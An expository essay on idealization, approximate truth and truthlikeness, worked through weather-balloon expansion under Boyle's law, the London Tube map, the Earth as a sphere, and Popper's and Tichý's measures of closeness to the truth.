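# Idealization and approximate truth as standards for simplified answers

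## How a simplified answer can depart from the truth

Idealization is the deliberate use of a false assumption to simplify something. Approximate truth means being nearly true, within some margin. Philosophers of science use both ideas to explain how an answer can be good without being exactly true. For example, a teacher may call the Earth a sphere, or a physicist may calculate the pressure of a gas as if its molecules never affected one another.

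Philosophers disagree about what makes a simplified answer good. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* describes two camps. Veritists hold that an explanation must consist of truths or near-truths, and that false assumptions only help people reach them. Their opponents, including Potochnik, hold that an assumption can add to understanding because it is false. The dispute developed around scientific models. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) extends it to AI, where engineers give simplified accounts of how a machine-learning model reached a decision. The dispute also bears on the answers that AI systems themselves give to people who know less than the system does.

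### One question, three answers

On a page about launching weather balloons, the US National Weather Service explains in half a sentence why a balloon swells as it rises: "it encounters lower pressure and expands". The explanation contains nothing false, but it leaves out how much the balloon swells.

For a figure one needs a law. Boyle's law, which dates from the 1660s, relates the volume of a gas to its pressure: at a constant temperature, halving the pressure doubles the volume. The pressures can come from the US Standard Atmosphere, a reference description of the air at each height, which Engineering ToolBox's *U.S. Standard Atmosphere* sets out as a table. The pressure is 101.3 kilopascals at sea level and 1.197 at 30 km, roughly where weather balloons burst, so

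volume at 30 km ÷ volume at the ground = 101.3 ÷ 1.197 ≈ 85.

By Boyle's law alone, a balloon 1.5 m wide at release would be 6.6 m wide at that height. But the air there is at −46.6 °C, against 15 °C at the ground, and a colder gas takes up less room. If the gas in the balloon is as cold as the air around it, multiplying the Boyle's law volume by the ratio of the absolute temperatures, 226.5 ÷ 288.2, gives about 67 times its volume at release. Boyle's law alone overstates the volume by 27 per cent and the width by about 8 per cent.

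| Height | Growth in volume, pressure alone | Growth with cooling counted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.13 times | 1.10 times | 2% |
| 10 km | 3.8 times | 3.0 times | 29% |
| 20 km | 18 times | 14 times | 33% |
| 30 km | 85 times | 67 times | 27% |

A simplified claim's range of validity is the set of conditions under which its error stays within what the user accepts. Someone who accepts an error of 5 per cent, for example, can use Boyle's law up to about 2 km.

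The corrected figure assumes that the gas stays at the temperature of the air outside, which is not quite true. A gas cools as it expands, and the gas in a rising balloon would cool faster than the air does with height, so heat flows in from the air. Gallice, Wienhold and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling the ascent of sounding balloons*, built a model that calculates this in steps of a second or less. In each step, the model first expands the gas with no heat entering, then adds the heat that flows in, and then corrects the balloon's size for the warming. Without this heat, by their formula, helium would expand to only about 14 times its starting volume on the way to 30 km and would end up near −224 °C.

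Over ten night flights, the model's error in the height at which the balloon burst averaged 1.4 km, against 2.7 km for a simpler model in which every balloon climbs at a steady 5 metres a second. Some of that gain comes from a better treatment of air drag, and the drag figures came from the same ten flights, so the comparison slightly favours the newer model. The newer model is the most careful of the three answers, but it still contains falsehoods. Gallice and colleagues treat the balloon as a skinless bubble with equal pressure inside and out, and they assume that the gas follows the ideal gas law, a simple rule that no real gas obeys exactly. They also leave out sunlight, which restricts the model to night flights, and their drag curve fits only one type of balloon, whereas the half-sentence from the Weather Service holds for any weather balloon, by day or night.

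### Omission, approximation and idealization

An omission leaves out a detail without saying anything false about it. "The train leaves at 9:10" omits the platform. Philosophers usually call this abstraction, and they disagree about whether it can misrepresent. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* traces to Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith, an abstraction leaves some matters out, and what remains is true. Others allow that an abstraction can be false, for instance when it neglects a cause that matters. Sanchez Dorado, in *Abstraction as strategy*, counts abstraction as a form of misrepresentation, since someone has to select the features that are presumably relevant. The half-sentence about the balloon offers some support for both views, because it is true without mentioning heat but could easily lead a reader to think that only pressure matters.

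An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of describing the period of a pendulum on the wall as "roughly two seconds".

An idealization is a deliberate false assumption that simplifies a system. One example is treating the ice on a skating rink as frictionless, when real ice has a little friction. Someone who believes the ice has no friction is mistaken rather than idealizing, because the false assumption isn't deliberate.

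An idealized model is the whole description that someone builds with such assumptions. One example is the Standard Atmosphere, which contains no weather, so in it the temperature in Lafayette, Indiana, would always be 56.86 °F, according to course notes from Purdue University. Potochnik writes that the model should be approximately true, but the assumptions that go into it need not be. The assumption of no weather is false, but engineers still get usable pressures from the Standard Atmosphere's table.

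The same equation can be an approximation or part of an idealized model, depending on what the speaker is describing. LSE's *Idealisation*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows this with a skydiver. Dropping air resistance from the equation for the fall leaves v = gt, where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and t is time. This equation approximates the real skydiver's speed fairly well for the first few seconds. It is also exactly true of an imaginary skydiver in a vacuum, whom one might study as a stand-in for the real one. The philosopher John Norton, who drew this distinction, calls the stand-in an "idealization". Potochnik uses the word for the false assumption, here that there is no air. Her usage is more convenient for identifying exactly what in an answer is false.

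### The Underground map

Sullivan uses the London Tube map to show that an idealization "does more than leave out detail". Harry Beck's redesign of the map in the early 1930s used straight lines and a few fixed angles, and shortened the distances between outlying stations. Officials at first rejected the design as too radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The map London has in its head* (2013), but printed 750,000 pocket copies in January 1933.

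The London Underground map omits streets, but it distorts distances and directions. In *Mind the Map!*, Guo (2010) gives the example of Notting Hill Gate, which is south of Paddington but appears to the west of it on the map. According to the blog Mapping London, the journey from Chalfont & Latimer to Chesham, at the far end of the Metropolitan line, covers several kilometres but looks shorter on the map than a 200-metre hop in the centre. By one test that Guo reports, the map captures about four per cent of the variation in the real spatial relationships. It does correctly show the sequence of stations on each line and the connections between lines, as The Independent's *Great Works* observes.

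Passengers can see that the Tube map leaves out London's streets, but they can't tell from the map that Notting Hill Gate is in the wrong place. Such distortions affect how people travel. Guo (2011), in *Mind the map!*, studied which routes passengers took when they had a choice, and found that a one per cent difference in a route's length on the map affected the choice about twice as much as a one per cent difference in actual travel time. Some passengers took a route that looked shorter but was longer. The result held even for the most experienced passengers, who could check the map against their own journeys.

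The map may still be a good one despite its distortion. A map drawn to scale would be hard to read and awkward to carry, as Guo notes, and the distortion directs attention to the places where a passenger has to decide something. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, eventually made separate maps for people on foot. *TfL releases first official 'walk the Tube' map for London* (Osborne, 2015) reported that the first gives walking times between stations and puts Leicester Square less than five minutes from Covent Garden. A year later, TfL's *New Tube map launched to help get Londoners walking* announced a version that gives step counts.

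### Four senses of "correct"

People who disagree about whether the Tube map is correct may only be using the word "correct" differently, since it has at least four meanings when applied to an answer.

The strictest standard is literal truth, which requires everything in the answer to be exactly true. The half-sentence about the balloon meets this standard, but "85 times" does not. "67 times" also fails if one takes the skin and the flow of heat into account.

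Under a more forgiving standard, an answer only has to be close to the truth. "67 times" is then better than "85 times", and both are far better than "14 times", the figure for a balloon that lets in no heat. The half-sentence is harder to rank because it contains no error but hardly any information. Philosophers use the term "approximate truth" when they judge a claim only by its accuracy, and "truthlikeness" when they also consider how informative it is.

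A simplified answer can also be judged by what the hearer takes it to mean. *Pop Goes the Balloon!* (2017), a page in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, gives the volume of a weather balloon at 30,000 m as "100 times greater" than at the ground. No reader takes that for a measurement. The National Weather Service's *What is a radiosonde?* puts the balloon's width at about 1.5 m on release and 6 to 8 m at bursting, which implies that its volume grows 64 to 152 times, so the figure is fair enough as most people would understand it. The Tube map is harder to judge by this standard, because it gives false beliefs to passengers who read it as a guide to distances but not to those who read it only as a plan of connections. Guo's passengers seem to have done some of both.

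An answer can be good enough for a particular use despite its errors. Philosophers of modelling call this adequacy for purpose. In *Statistical Tests Exploring a Subset of Variables Related to Balloon Burst Altitude*, Agrimson, Lenarz and colleagues used Boyle's law alone to estimate how much balloons swell in the last ten minutes before they burst, and got an average factor of 1.4. In that time a balloon climbs about 3 km and the air temperature changes by about three degrees, so ignoring temperature introduces an error of about one per cent. Reading the pressures off a graph, which they name as a significant possible source of error, affected the result more. Over the whole flight, however, ignoring temperature gives an error of 27 per cent.

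### When the answerer knows more than the asker

A simplified answer does little harm when the listener knows the subject as well as the speaker. A meteorologist who hears a colleague say that a balloon swells because the pressure drops can fill in what was left out, and will object if it matters. A child who has never heard that gases cool as they expand cannot tell that the explanation omitted this.

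Whoever answers a question chooses how to simplify the answer. Potochnik stresses that scientists decide what to emphasize, take into account and idealize, and that these decisions shape the explanation without changing any fact about the world. The scientists in her examples mostly make these choices to suit their own research. When one party explains something to another, the explainer chooses based on a guess about what the listener needs, and the listener may never learn that anyone made a choice.

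TfL was in this position for years. It had a geographically accurate map of the network but did not offer it to passengers. It had made the map for planning engineering works, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead anybody. The map became public in 2015 after someone filed a Freedom of Information request, and TfL then agreed to put it on its website (mySociety, *It's the tube map but not as you know it*, 2015). Until then, a passenger who doubted the ordinary map had no official one to check it against.

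Sometimes the asker can catch an error without outside help. *Pop Goes the Balloon!* says that the balloon grows a hundredfold, and that it is 1.5 m wide at launch and about 10 m wide at 30,000 m. A sphere that widens that much grows nearly 300 times in volume, so the figures cannot all be right. The Standard Atmosphere suggests that the 10 m figure is wrong. If the page had given only the widths, most readers would not have noticed the error.

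Four questions therefore apply to any simplified answer, from the round Earth to a proof that a machine has found, and one can ask them before choosing between theories of simplification:

- What exactly is false in it?
- How large is the error?
- For whom, and for what use, does the error matter?
- Could the asker find out?

The answer "85 times" falsely assumes that the gas stays as warm as it was on the ground, which overstates the volume by 27 per cent. The error doesn't matter to a museum visitor, but it might matter to a balloonist who has to predict where a payload will come down. If the balloon bursts once it has grown to 67 times its volume on the ground, Boyle's law alone puts the burst at about 28.4 km instead of 30. The balloonist can find the mistake in a minute with a table of the atmosphere. The visitor could use the same table, but wouldn't know from the number 85 to look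 up the temperature.

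## "The Earth is a sphere": rounded and loosely worded claims

The balloon figures in the previous section came from a law and a table, but most simplified answers are ordinary sentences that nobody calculated. "The Earth is a sphere" is one such approximation. Nobody disputes the size of its error, but philosophers and linguists disagree about whether such sentences are false at all, and about what makes their errors acceptable.

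### What the sphere costs

Sea level is about 6,378 km from the Earth's centre at the equator and about 6,357 km at the poles, because the Earth's rotation makes it bulge. The usual measure of the bulge is the flattening:

flattening = (6,378.14 − 6,356.75) ÷ 6,378.14 ≈ 1/298.

Anyone who wants to treat the Earth as a sphere normally uses an average radius of 6,371 km.

Calling the Earth a sphere hardly misleads a schoolchild. To match the Earth's shape, a classroom globe 30 cm wide would need to be only 1 mm shorter from pole to pole. A child who calculates the distance round the equator from the Earth's average radius gets 40,030 km instead of 40,075 km, an error of about 0.1 per cent.

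If a pilot treats the Earth as a sphere, a flight due north from the equator to latitude 30° comes out at 3,336 km, while the real distance is 3,320 km. At 900 km/h the difference is about a minute of flying, and a headwind of 10 km/h would add more than twice that. The sphere is therefore accurate enough for estimating fuel but not for finding the runway in cloud, since a navigation system that used it to convert distance flown into latitude would be wrong by 16 km.

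For a satellite operator the error is much more serious. Around a perfectly spherical Earth, the plane of a satellite's orbit would keep the same direction in space, apart from small disturbances from the Moon and the Sun. The extra mass at the equator makes the plane turn:

turning rate ≈ −1.5 × J₂ × (R ÷ a)² × n × cos i.

Here J₂ is about 0.00108 and measures the effect of the bulge on gravity, R is the equatorial radius, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed, and i is the tilt of the orbit to the equator. A satellite 400 km up at a tilt of 51.6°, roughly the orbit of the International Space Station, covers about 5,600 degrees a day, so its orbital plane turns westwards by 5 degrees a day. After one day, an operator who assumed a spherical Earth would be wrong by more than 550 km about where the orbit crosses the equator. Some operators depend on this effect to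 photograph each place at the same local time. They choose a tilt at which the plane turns eastwards by just under a degree a day, which keeps pace with the Sun.

### Flat, spherical, flattened

In *The Relativity of Wrong*, the science writer Isaac Asimov (1989) used the shape of the Earth to answer a reader who claimed that every century's scientists turn out to be wrong. Asimov replied that people who thought the Earth was flat and people who thought it was spherical were both wrong, but that anyone who thinks them equally wrong is "wronger than both of them put together". He compared the errors by how far the Earth's surface curves away over a mile.

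| Shape | Curvature over one mile |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0 |
| Sphere | 8 inches |
| Flattened sphere | 7.973 to 8.027 inches |
| Slightly pear-shaped | differs from the flattened sphere by millionths of an inch |

Replacing a flat Earth with a spherical one changes the figure by 8 inches, while replacing the sphere with a flattened one changes it by at most 0.027 inches, about 300 times less. The last row comes from the satellite Vanguard I, which showed in 1958 that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator. Asimov concludes that old theories are better described as incomplete than as wrong, because each correction has been smaller than the one before.

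Even the flat-Earth model is accurate enough for some purposes. A builder who lays out a 100-metre wall as if the Earth were flat is off by less than a millimetre. But the surface's drop below a level line grows with the square of the distance, reaching about 67 feet over ten miles. Asimov grants that the tiny difference from flatness "mounts up" and ruins large maps and long sea voyages. He also notes that a flat Earth must either go on for ever or have an edge, and that mistake can't be measured in inches per mile.

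His ranking convincingly orders the shapes by curvature, but it does not show how much each error matters. The satellite operator's problem comes entirely from the small difference between the sphere and the flattened sphere. The problem of truthlikeness, covered in the next section, is whether claims can be ranked by everything they imply rather than by one chosen quantity.

### False, true or just rough

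The linguist Peter Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, holds that such sentences are false. If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false, although it would be unreasonable to complain about it. He thinks adding "exactly" does not change the conditions under which the sentence is true. It only reduces the slack, the amount of error a speaker can get away with. Similarly, people will call a slightly uneven ball "spherical", but "perfectly spherical" allows less unevenness.

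Lasersohn describes the slack as a halo around the strict meaning of an expression. The halo contains everything that differs from the strict meaning only in ways the people talking can ignore, ordered by closeness to that meaning. In a geography lesson, the halo of "a sphere" would include the Earth's real shape. But closeness alone doesn't decide what people can ignore. In Lasersohn's example, attackers are waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can accept "the townspeople are asleep" if a few insomniacs are pottering about at home, but not if the few who are awake are standing guard.

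The halo always includes the strict meaning, so it can only make a claim easier to satisfy. The philosopher Daniel Hoek (2018), in *Conversational Exculpature*, objects that loose talk sometimes makes a claim harder to satisfy. "Rob is not six foot one" is strictly true if Rob is 6 feet 1.03 inches tall, but most listeners would take it to mean that he is nowhere near six foot one. Similarly, "The Earth is not a sphere" is strictly true, but a child who heard it from a believer in a flat Earth would get a much worse idea of the planet's shape than a child who heard the strictly false "The Earth is a sphere."

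In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin considered theclaim "France is hexagonal". He thought that a senior general might find it accurate enough, but that a geographer would not. He could see what someone would mean by calling it true for certain purposes, but he concluded that it is a rough description and "not a true or a false one".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) interprets that denial as applying to the sentence on its own. Someone who uses the sentence on a particular occasion, for a clear purpose, can still state a truth. Another of Austin's examples is "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma", which is fair enough in a school book but perhaps not in a work of historical research, because Raglan's orders never reached some of his subordinates. On this reading, a teacher who says that the Earth is a sphere says something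 true, but an engineer who says it while planning an orbit says something false. Austin insists that this does not mean whatever works is true, since the truth of what a speaker says still depends on the facts.

One could also keep "The Earth is a sphere" literally true by giving "sphere" a second, looser meaning. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* considers this idea for "9 o'clock", which would need one meaning that covers 8:55 to 9:05 and presumably others for longer and shorter intervals. The expression would then have many meanings, and a listener would still need some way to pick the right one.

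### A truth inside the falsehood

In *Aboutness* (2014), the philosopher Stephen Yablo treats many false statements as true about part of their subject. Morton (2014), reviewing the book, quotes Yablo's remark that "truths come to us wrapped in larger falsehoods". *Logical Subtraction and Partial Truth* (2008), a blog post about Yablo's lectures, gives the example "the number of dragons is zero". If numbers do not exist, the sentence is literally false, but what it conveys about dragons is still true.

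The claim that the Earth is a sphere can be divided in a similar way. Someone who calls the Earth a sphere to explain why ships disappear hull first is right that its surface curves away in every direction. The claim about distance from the centre is harder to classify, because a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km gives a slightly wrong distance at nearly every latitude. Yablo counts a statement as partly true if some part of it is wholly true, but an abstract for a talk at the Collège de France raises the possibility that some statements have a part that is only half-true.

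Hoek gives a procedure for finding the truth that a speaker gets across. It starts from the literal claim, an assumption that the speaker makes for convenience, and the question that people are discussing. The message is then whatever meets these conditions:

- It concerns the question and nothing else.
- Wherever the convenient assumption holds, the message and the literal claim are either both true or both false.
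- The assumption leaves every answer to the question open.

When someone says "Rob is six foot one", the question is Rob's height to the nearest inch, and it is convenient to assume that his height is a whole number of inches. Under that assumption, he is exactly 6'1" if and only if he is between 6'0.5" and 6'1.5". The speaker communicates the range because it answers the question without adding anything further. The assumption also leaves every answer open, since a whole number of inches could be any height to the nearest inch. The same height is 185.42 cm, but a speaker who gives that figure is committed to within 0.005 cm, because the scale has finer steps.

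By Hoek's method, "sea level is 6,400 km from the Earth's centre" is true everywhere, because the actual distance ranges from 6,357 to 6,378 km and always rounds to 6,400. "Sea level is 6,371 km from the Earth's centre" is true to the nearest kilometre only in narrow bands around 35° north and south. The 6,371 km figure is correct as an average, but 6,400 km is the safer answer for someone asking about a particular place.

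Hoek does not excuse every false detail that falls outside the question. If someone asks which city Louis Armstrong lived in during the sixties, and is told that he and his wife got a nice place in Queens in the forties and stayed there, the speaker has claimed more than that Armstrong lived in New York. Likewise, a teacher who volunteers a false age for the Earth while explaining its shape would be making a claim about its age as well.

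### What the listener concludes

In *Truthfulness and Relevance* (2002), the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber doubt that speakers aim at literal truth. They argue that listeners expect relevance, meaning roughly that what they learn will be worth the effort of understanding it. In one of their examples, Mary proposes a cycling holiday in Holland and adds that "Holland is flat". Peter concludes, correctly, that there will be no mountain roads. He could also conclude, falsely, that Holland has no hills at all, but he is unlikely to bother. On this view, a loose claim is acceptable when the conclusions the listener actually draws are true.

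In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Sperber, van der Henst and Carles (2002) report three experiments suggesting that people care more about relevance than strict truth. When strangers asked for the time in public places, people gave it either to the minute or rounded to the nearest five minutes, depending on how useful they thought the exact time would be. Some people with digital watches rounded too, although reading out the display would have been easier.

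Wilson and Sperber also show why a margin of error poorly describes what listeners accept. A student who heard that a lecture starts at "five o'clock" will not mind much if it starts at 5:10, but will mind if it starts at 4:50, though the error is the same size. Fuel planning has the same asymmetry. Treating the Earth as a sphere overstates the length of a flight from the equator to 30° north by 16 km, which leaves fuel to spare. But it understates a flight from 60° north to the North Pole by 12 km, which leaves the pilot with slightly too little.

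### Adequacy for purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, developed adequacy for purpose as a standard for scientific models. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that a model's adequacy depends not only on how well it matches the thing it represents, but also on who uses it, how and in what circumstances. A margin of error accounts only for the match, and tests of AI systems often rely on one to grade numerical answers.

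An exact formula for the flattened Earth is more accurate than the sphere, but it would be useless to a ten-year-old who cannot follow it. How people use the model also matters. A pilot who plans a route using the spherical model and then checks the aircraft's position by satellite will never notice the 16 km error, but a pilot who relies on the model alone might miss the airport.

Purpose also determines which features have to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, and points out that no scale model is faithful in every respect. An engineer could use such a car to study how air flows round the real one but not to measure its braking distance, and could not learn this from an overall percentage of accuracy.

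Unlike Austin's view, Parker's standard does not change what counts as true. The description of the Earth as a sphere can be adequate for a geography lesson and still be false.

### When nobody knows what the answer is for

All these accounts rely on a purpose, a question or an audience. Suppose a teacher writes "The Earth is a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km" on a web page for ten-year-olds, and a student later copies the sentence into a program that predicts a satellite's path. The prediction will soon be off by hundreds of kilometres.

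On Lasersohn's account, the sentence was false from the start, and the slack that made it acceptable in the lesson was lost when the student copied the words. This explains what went wrong but gives the teacher little guidance. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, complains that Lasersohn does not discuss how the conversation creates the slack. That is a little harsh, since Lasersohn does briefly suggest that a speaker may depart from the truth when the exact truth would require superfluous detail. But a speaker who doesn't know the audience can't tell which details are superfluous.

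Austin could say that the teacher stated a truth and the student used the same words to state a falsehood. His view has more trouble with an answer that has no known purpose. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Austin, a person who says "France is hexagonal" out of the blue says nothing true or false. That seems to make "the Earth is a sphere" no truer than "the Earth is flat" whenever someone asks about the Earth's shape without giving a reason, which is hard to believe. Austin has a partial reply, because he also calls the French example "pretty good as a pretty rough statement", and "the Earth is flat" would be a much rougher one. A speaker can also remove the difficulty by explaining how to take the sentence.

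Hoek accepts that an unclear question can make a message ambiguous. He imagines someone saying that Amy got back from Alexandria before Nut, the Egyptian sky goddess, swallowed the sun. The speaker means that Amy returned before sunset, but the sun sets about an hour later in Tripoli than in Alexandria, and only the topic of conversation shows which sunset is meant. He replies that a listener usually needs only a rough idea of the question to understand the message. This seems right for the Earth. A child, a sailor and a pilot can all take "the Earth is a sphere" to mean that it is closer to a sphere than to a disc or any other simple shape. The satellite operator, however, needs to know how the Earth differs from a sphere, and assuming a simple shape for convenience rules out the correct answer. For the operator, the sentence has no harmless loose reading, and it is literally false.

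Wilson and Sperber could reply that the teacher is responsible only for conclusions that the class was likely to draw, but that excuses the teacher without helping the student. People who tell strangers the time don't need to be told why they were asked, because they guess the reason from the circumstances. Such guesses will tend to fail someone with an unusual purpose, like the radio technician in one of Wilson and Sperber's examples, who needs to know exactly when a lecture starts to broadcast it live.

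Adequacy for purpose cannot be judged until someone names a purpose. A defender of this standard can answer that the purpose may be broad, such as "any use in an ordinary classroom", and that the teacher can write it on the page. The teacher could also replace "the Earth is a sphere" with "the Earth is nearly a sphere, about 43 km wider at the equator than from pole to pole", which is short and stays true wherever anyone copies it. But a student who knew about the 43 km might still think it too small to matter for a satellite. To prevent that mistake, the teacher would have to add that the difference matters when calculating orbits, and a teacher who has never studied orbits would not know to add this.

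## The number of planets and a weather report: measuring closeness to the truth

The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is wrong, but much less wrong than "nine billion". "Zero or more" is true but tells the listener nothing. A teacher building a model of the solar system would do better with "nine", and buy one extra ball, than with "zero or more". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) similarly compares the true statement "The number of planets is not nine" with the false answer "nine", which is arguably closer to the whole truth.

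Asimov ranked shapes of the Earth by a single quantity, curvature, and guesses at the number of planets can likewise be ranked by their difference from the true number. This method doesn't work for "between seven and nine", which allows three numbers, or for a scientific theory that makes claims about many things at once. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who first tried to define truthlikeness, was concerned with such theories. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Popper's wish to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may be false but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Most past theories have turned out to be false, and if no false theory is closer to the truth than another, it is hard to say what scientists gained by replacing one with the next.

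### Closeness is not probability

An answer's closeness to the truth is different from its probability. For someone who knows that there are eight planets, the answer "seven" has a probability of zero, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out that it is about as close to the truth as a false answer can get. The answer "zero or more" has a probability of one but is far from the whole truth.

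Probability depends on the evidence someone has, while truthlikeness depends on the facts. Adding detail to a claim can never make it more probable, so an adviser who only wanted to avoid error would say as little as possible. But added detail can bring the claim closer to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* concludes that, of all the truths on some matter, the complete one is both the least probable on the evidence and the closest to the truth.

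### Popper's definition and the proof against it

Popper's definition, from the early 1960s, uses the consequences of a claim, meaning everything that follows from it logically. "There are nine planets" has true consequences, such as "there are fewer than a hundred planets", and false ones, such as "there are more than eight". On Popper's definition, claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if

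- A has all of B's true consequences,
- B has all of A's false consequences, and
- A has an extra true consequence or B has an extra false one.

This works well for true claims. "Exactly eight" is closer to the truth than "between seven and nine" because it implies everything that "between seven and nine" implies, and more.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition never ranks one false claim above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the general proof. The proof is easier to follow with two false answers to the number of planets, "nine" and "nine billion", where "nine" should rank as closer to the truth.

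1. "Nine" has a true consequence that "nine billion" lacks: "there are fewer than a hundred planets". It also has the false consequence "there are more than eight". Joining them gives "there are more than eight planets and fewer than a hundred". That is false, and it follows from "nine" but not from "nine billion". The extra truth has brought an extra falsehood with it.
2. "Nine billion" has a false consequence that "nine" lacks: "there are more than a hundred planets". Now take the sentence "if there are more than eight planets, there are more than a hundred". Logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false, and there are not more than eight planets, so this sentence is true. It follows from "nine billion" but not from "nine". The extra falsehood has brought an extra truth with it.

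Neither answer meets Popper's conditions for being closer to the truth than the other. The same construction works for any two false claims, because every false claim has at least one false consequence. A false claim also cannot be closer to the truth than a true one, because a true claim has no false consequences. So by Popper's definition, Newton's theory of gravity is no closer to the truth than a statement like "either it is raining or it isn't". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that truthlikeness did not need a precise logical definition.

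He was also tempted to ignore the false consequences and compare only the true ones, which would rank some false claims above others. But then "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" comes out closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because the cheese adds the consequence "either there are eight planets or the planets are made of green cheese". This is true because there are eight planets, and it does not follow from "nine planets" alone. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, since anyone could improve a false theory by adding nonsense to it. Comparing only true consequences also leaves the original example of "nine" and "nine billion" unranked, because neither follows from the other.

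### Counting only relevant consequences

Tichý tested definitions of closeness to the truth on a weather report with three features: hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The report "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

Counting true and false consequences doesn't reveal the difference. If logically equivalent claims count as one, the three features allow 256 different claims, and every false report that specifies all three features has exactly 64 true consequences and 64 false ones. The true consequences of "cold, dry and still" include "if it is hot, it is windy", which follows from "cold" only because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.

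Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner proposed leaving out such padding. They count only basic statements, such as "it is rainy", and "or" statements with no unnecessary part. "Cold or windy" follows from "cold", but it doesn't count, because it would still follow if any other statement replaced "windy". With this restriction, "hot and dry" is closer to the truth than "dry", since it has the same false part and an extra true one. "Dry" is closer than "cold and dry", which adds a false part. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the original version ranked every false claim below every true one, even a true claim with no content. Schurz and Weingartner addressed this in 2010 by assigning a weight to each relevant consequence and adding up the weights.

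Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, also count partial information. They treat all eight kinds of weather as equally likely and ask how far a claim raises or lowers the chance of each feature from one half. "Hot or rainy" allows six of the eight kinds. Four of the six are hot, so the chance of heat goes up from 1/2 to 2/3. Cevolani and Festa double the increase, so that certainty scores 1, which gives 1/3 for heat. Rain also gets 1/3. The chance of wind stays at one half, which scores 0. The average over the three features is

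(1/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.22.

"Hot, rainy and still" gets two features right and one wrong, so it scores (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. The false report is closer to the truth than the true but vaguer one. (In their own example the true weather is cold, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### Averaging the errors

Tichý and another philosopher, Risto Hilpinen, had by then instead compared possible states of the world with the actual one, ignoring consequences. In the weather example, a state's distance from the truth is the number of features on which it differs from the actual one. The actual state has no errors, three states have one error, three have two, and "cold, dry and still" has three.

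A claim about the weather usually allows several possible states. Hilpinen considered the allowed states closest to and farthest from the truth. The closest state measures the claim's approximate truth, and "zero or more planets" scores perfectly on this measure. The farthest state measures how much error the claim leaves open. Hilpinen ranked one claim above another only if it did at least as well on both measures and better on one. Under this rule, too, a false claim can never rank above a true one.

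Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested in 1977 averaging the number of errors in the best and worst states a statement allows, which makes some false statements count as closer to the truth than some true ones. But this average ignores the states in between. "Hot" and "hot or rainy" tie because both allow a best state with no errors and a worst state with two, although "hot" is more informative.

Tichý and Graham Oddie average over every state that a claim allows:

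| Claim | True? | Errors in the states it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Hot, rainy and still | no | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hot or rainy | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.17 |
| Any weather at all | yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 |
| Cold, dry and still | no | 3 | 3.0 |

The encyclopedia's figures of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold" are arithmetic errors. This matters a little, because the encyclopedia uses the figure for "hot" to show that the false report "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth than the true report "hot", when in fact they tie. The false report is still closer to the truth than "hot or rainy".

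That verdict is plausible for someone packing a suitcase. A traveller who hears "hot, rainy and still" packs light clothes and an umbrella and is surprised only by the wind, while one who hears "hot or rainy" doesn't know whether to pack either. For someone who plans to go sailing, though, the false report is wrong about the one feature that could be dangerous. The average gives all three features equal weight, which the logic doesn't justify. It also depends on hot, rainy and windy being the right features to count, and a different vocabulary can reverse the ranking.

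The averaging method gives the same ranking as Cevolani and Festa's measure. They prove that for three features their score always equals 1 − ⅔ × the average number of errors. "Hot or rainy", for example, again gets 1 − ⅔ × 1.17 ≈ 0.22. They call the result surprising because they built their measure on Popper's idea of true and false consequences, while Tichý and Oddie built theirs on likeness between states.

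### When a stronger truth scores worse

Popper thought that of two true claims, the more informative one must be closer to the truth. Averaging errors breaks this rule. "Hot or dry" and "hot, dry or windy" are both true, and "hot or dry" is more informative because it allows fewer states. Yet it averages 1.5 errors, the same as "any weather at all", while "hot, dry or windy" averages 1.43. Adding "or windy" allows one more state, "cold, rainy and windy", which has only one error and so lowers the average.

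Cevolani and Festa explain the result by the support each claim gives to truths and falsehoods. "Hot or dry" supports a truth (hot) and a falsehood (dry) equally, and these cancel out. Adding "or windy" gives a little support to another truth. This seems right about the listener, who has as much reason to expect a dry day as a hot one. Schurz and Weingartner's measure follows Popper's rule and gives "hot or dry" 1/6 and the weaker claim 1/9. Cevolani and Festa show that the problem doesn't arise for true claims that simply list features. For example, "hot and rainy" always scores higher than "hot".

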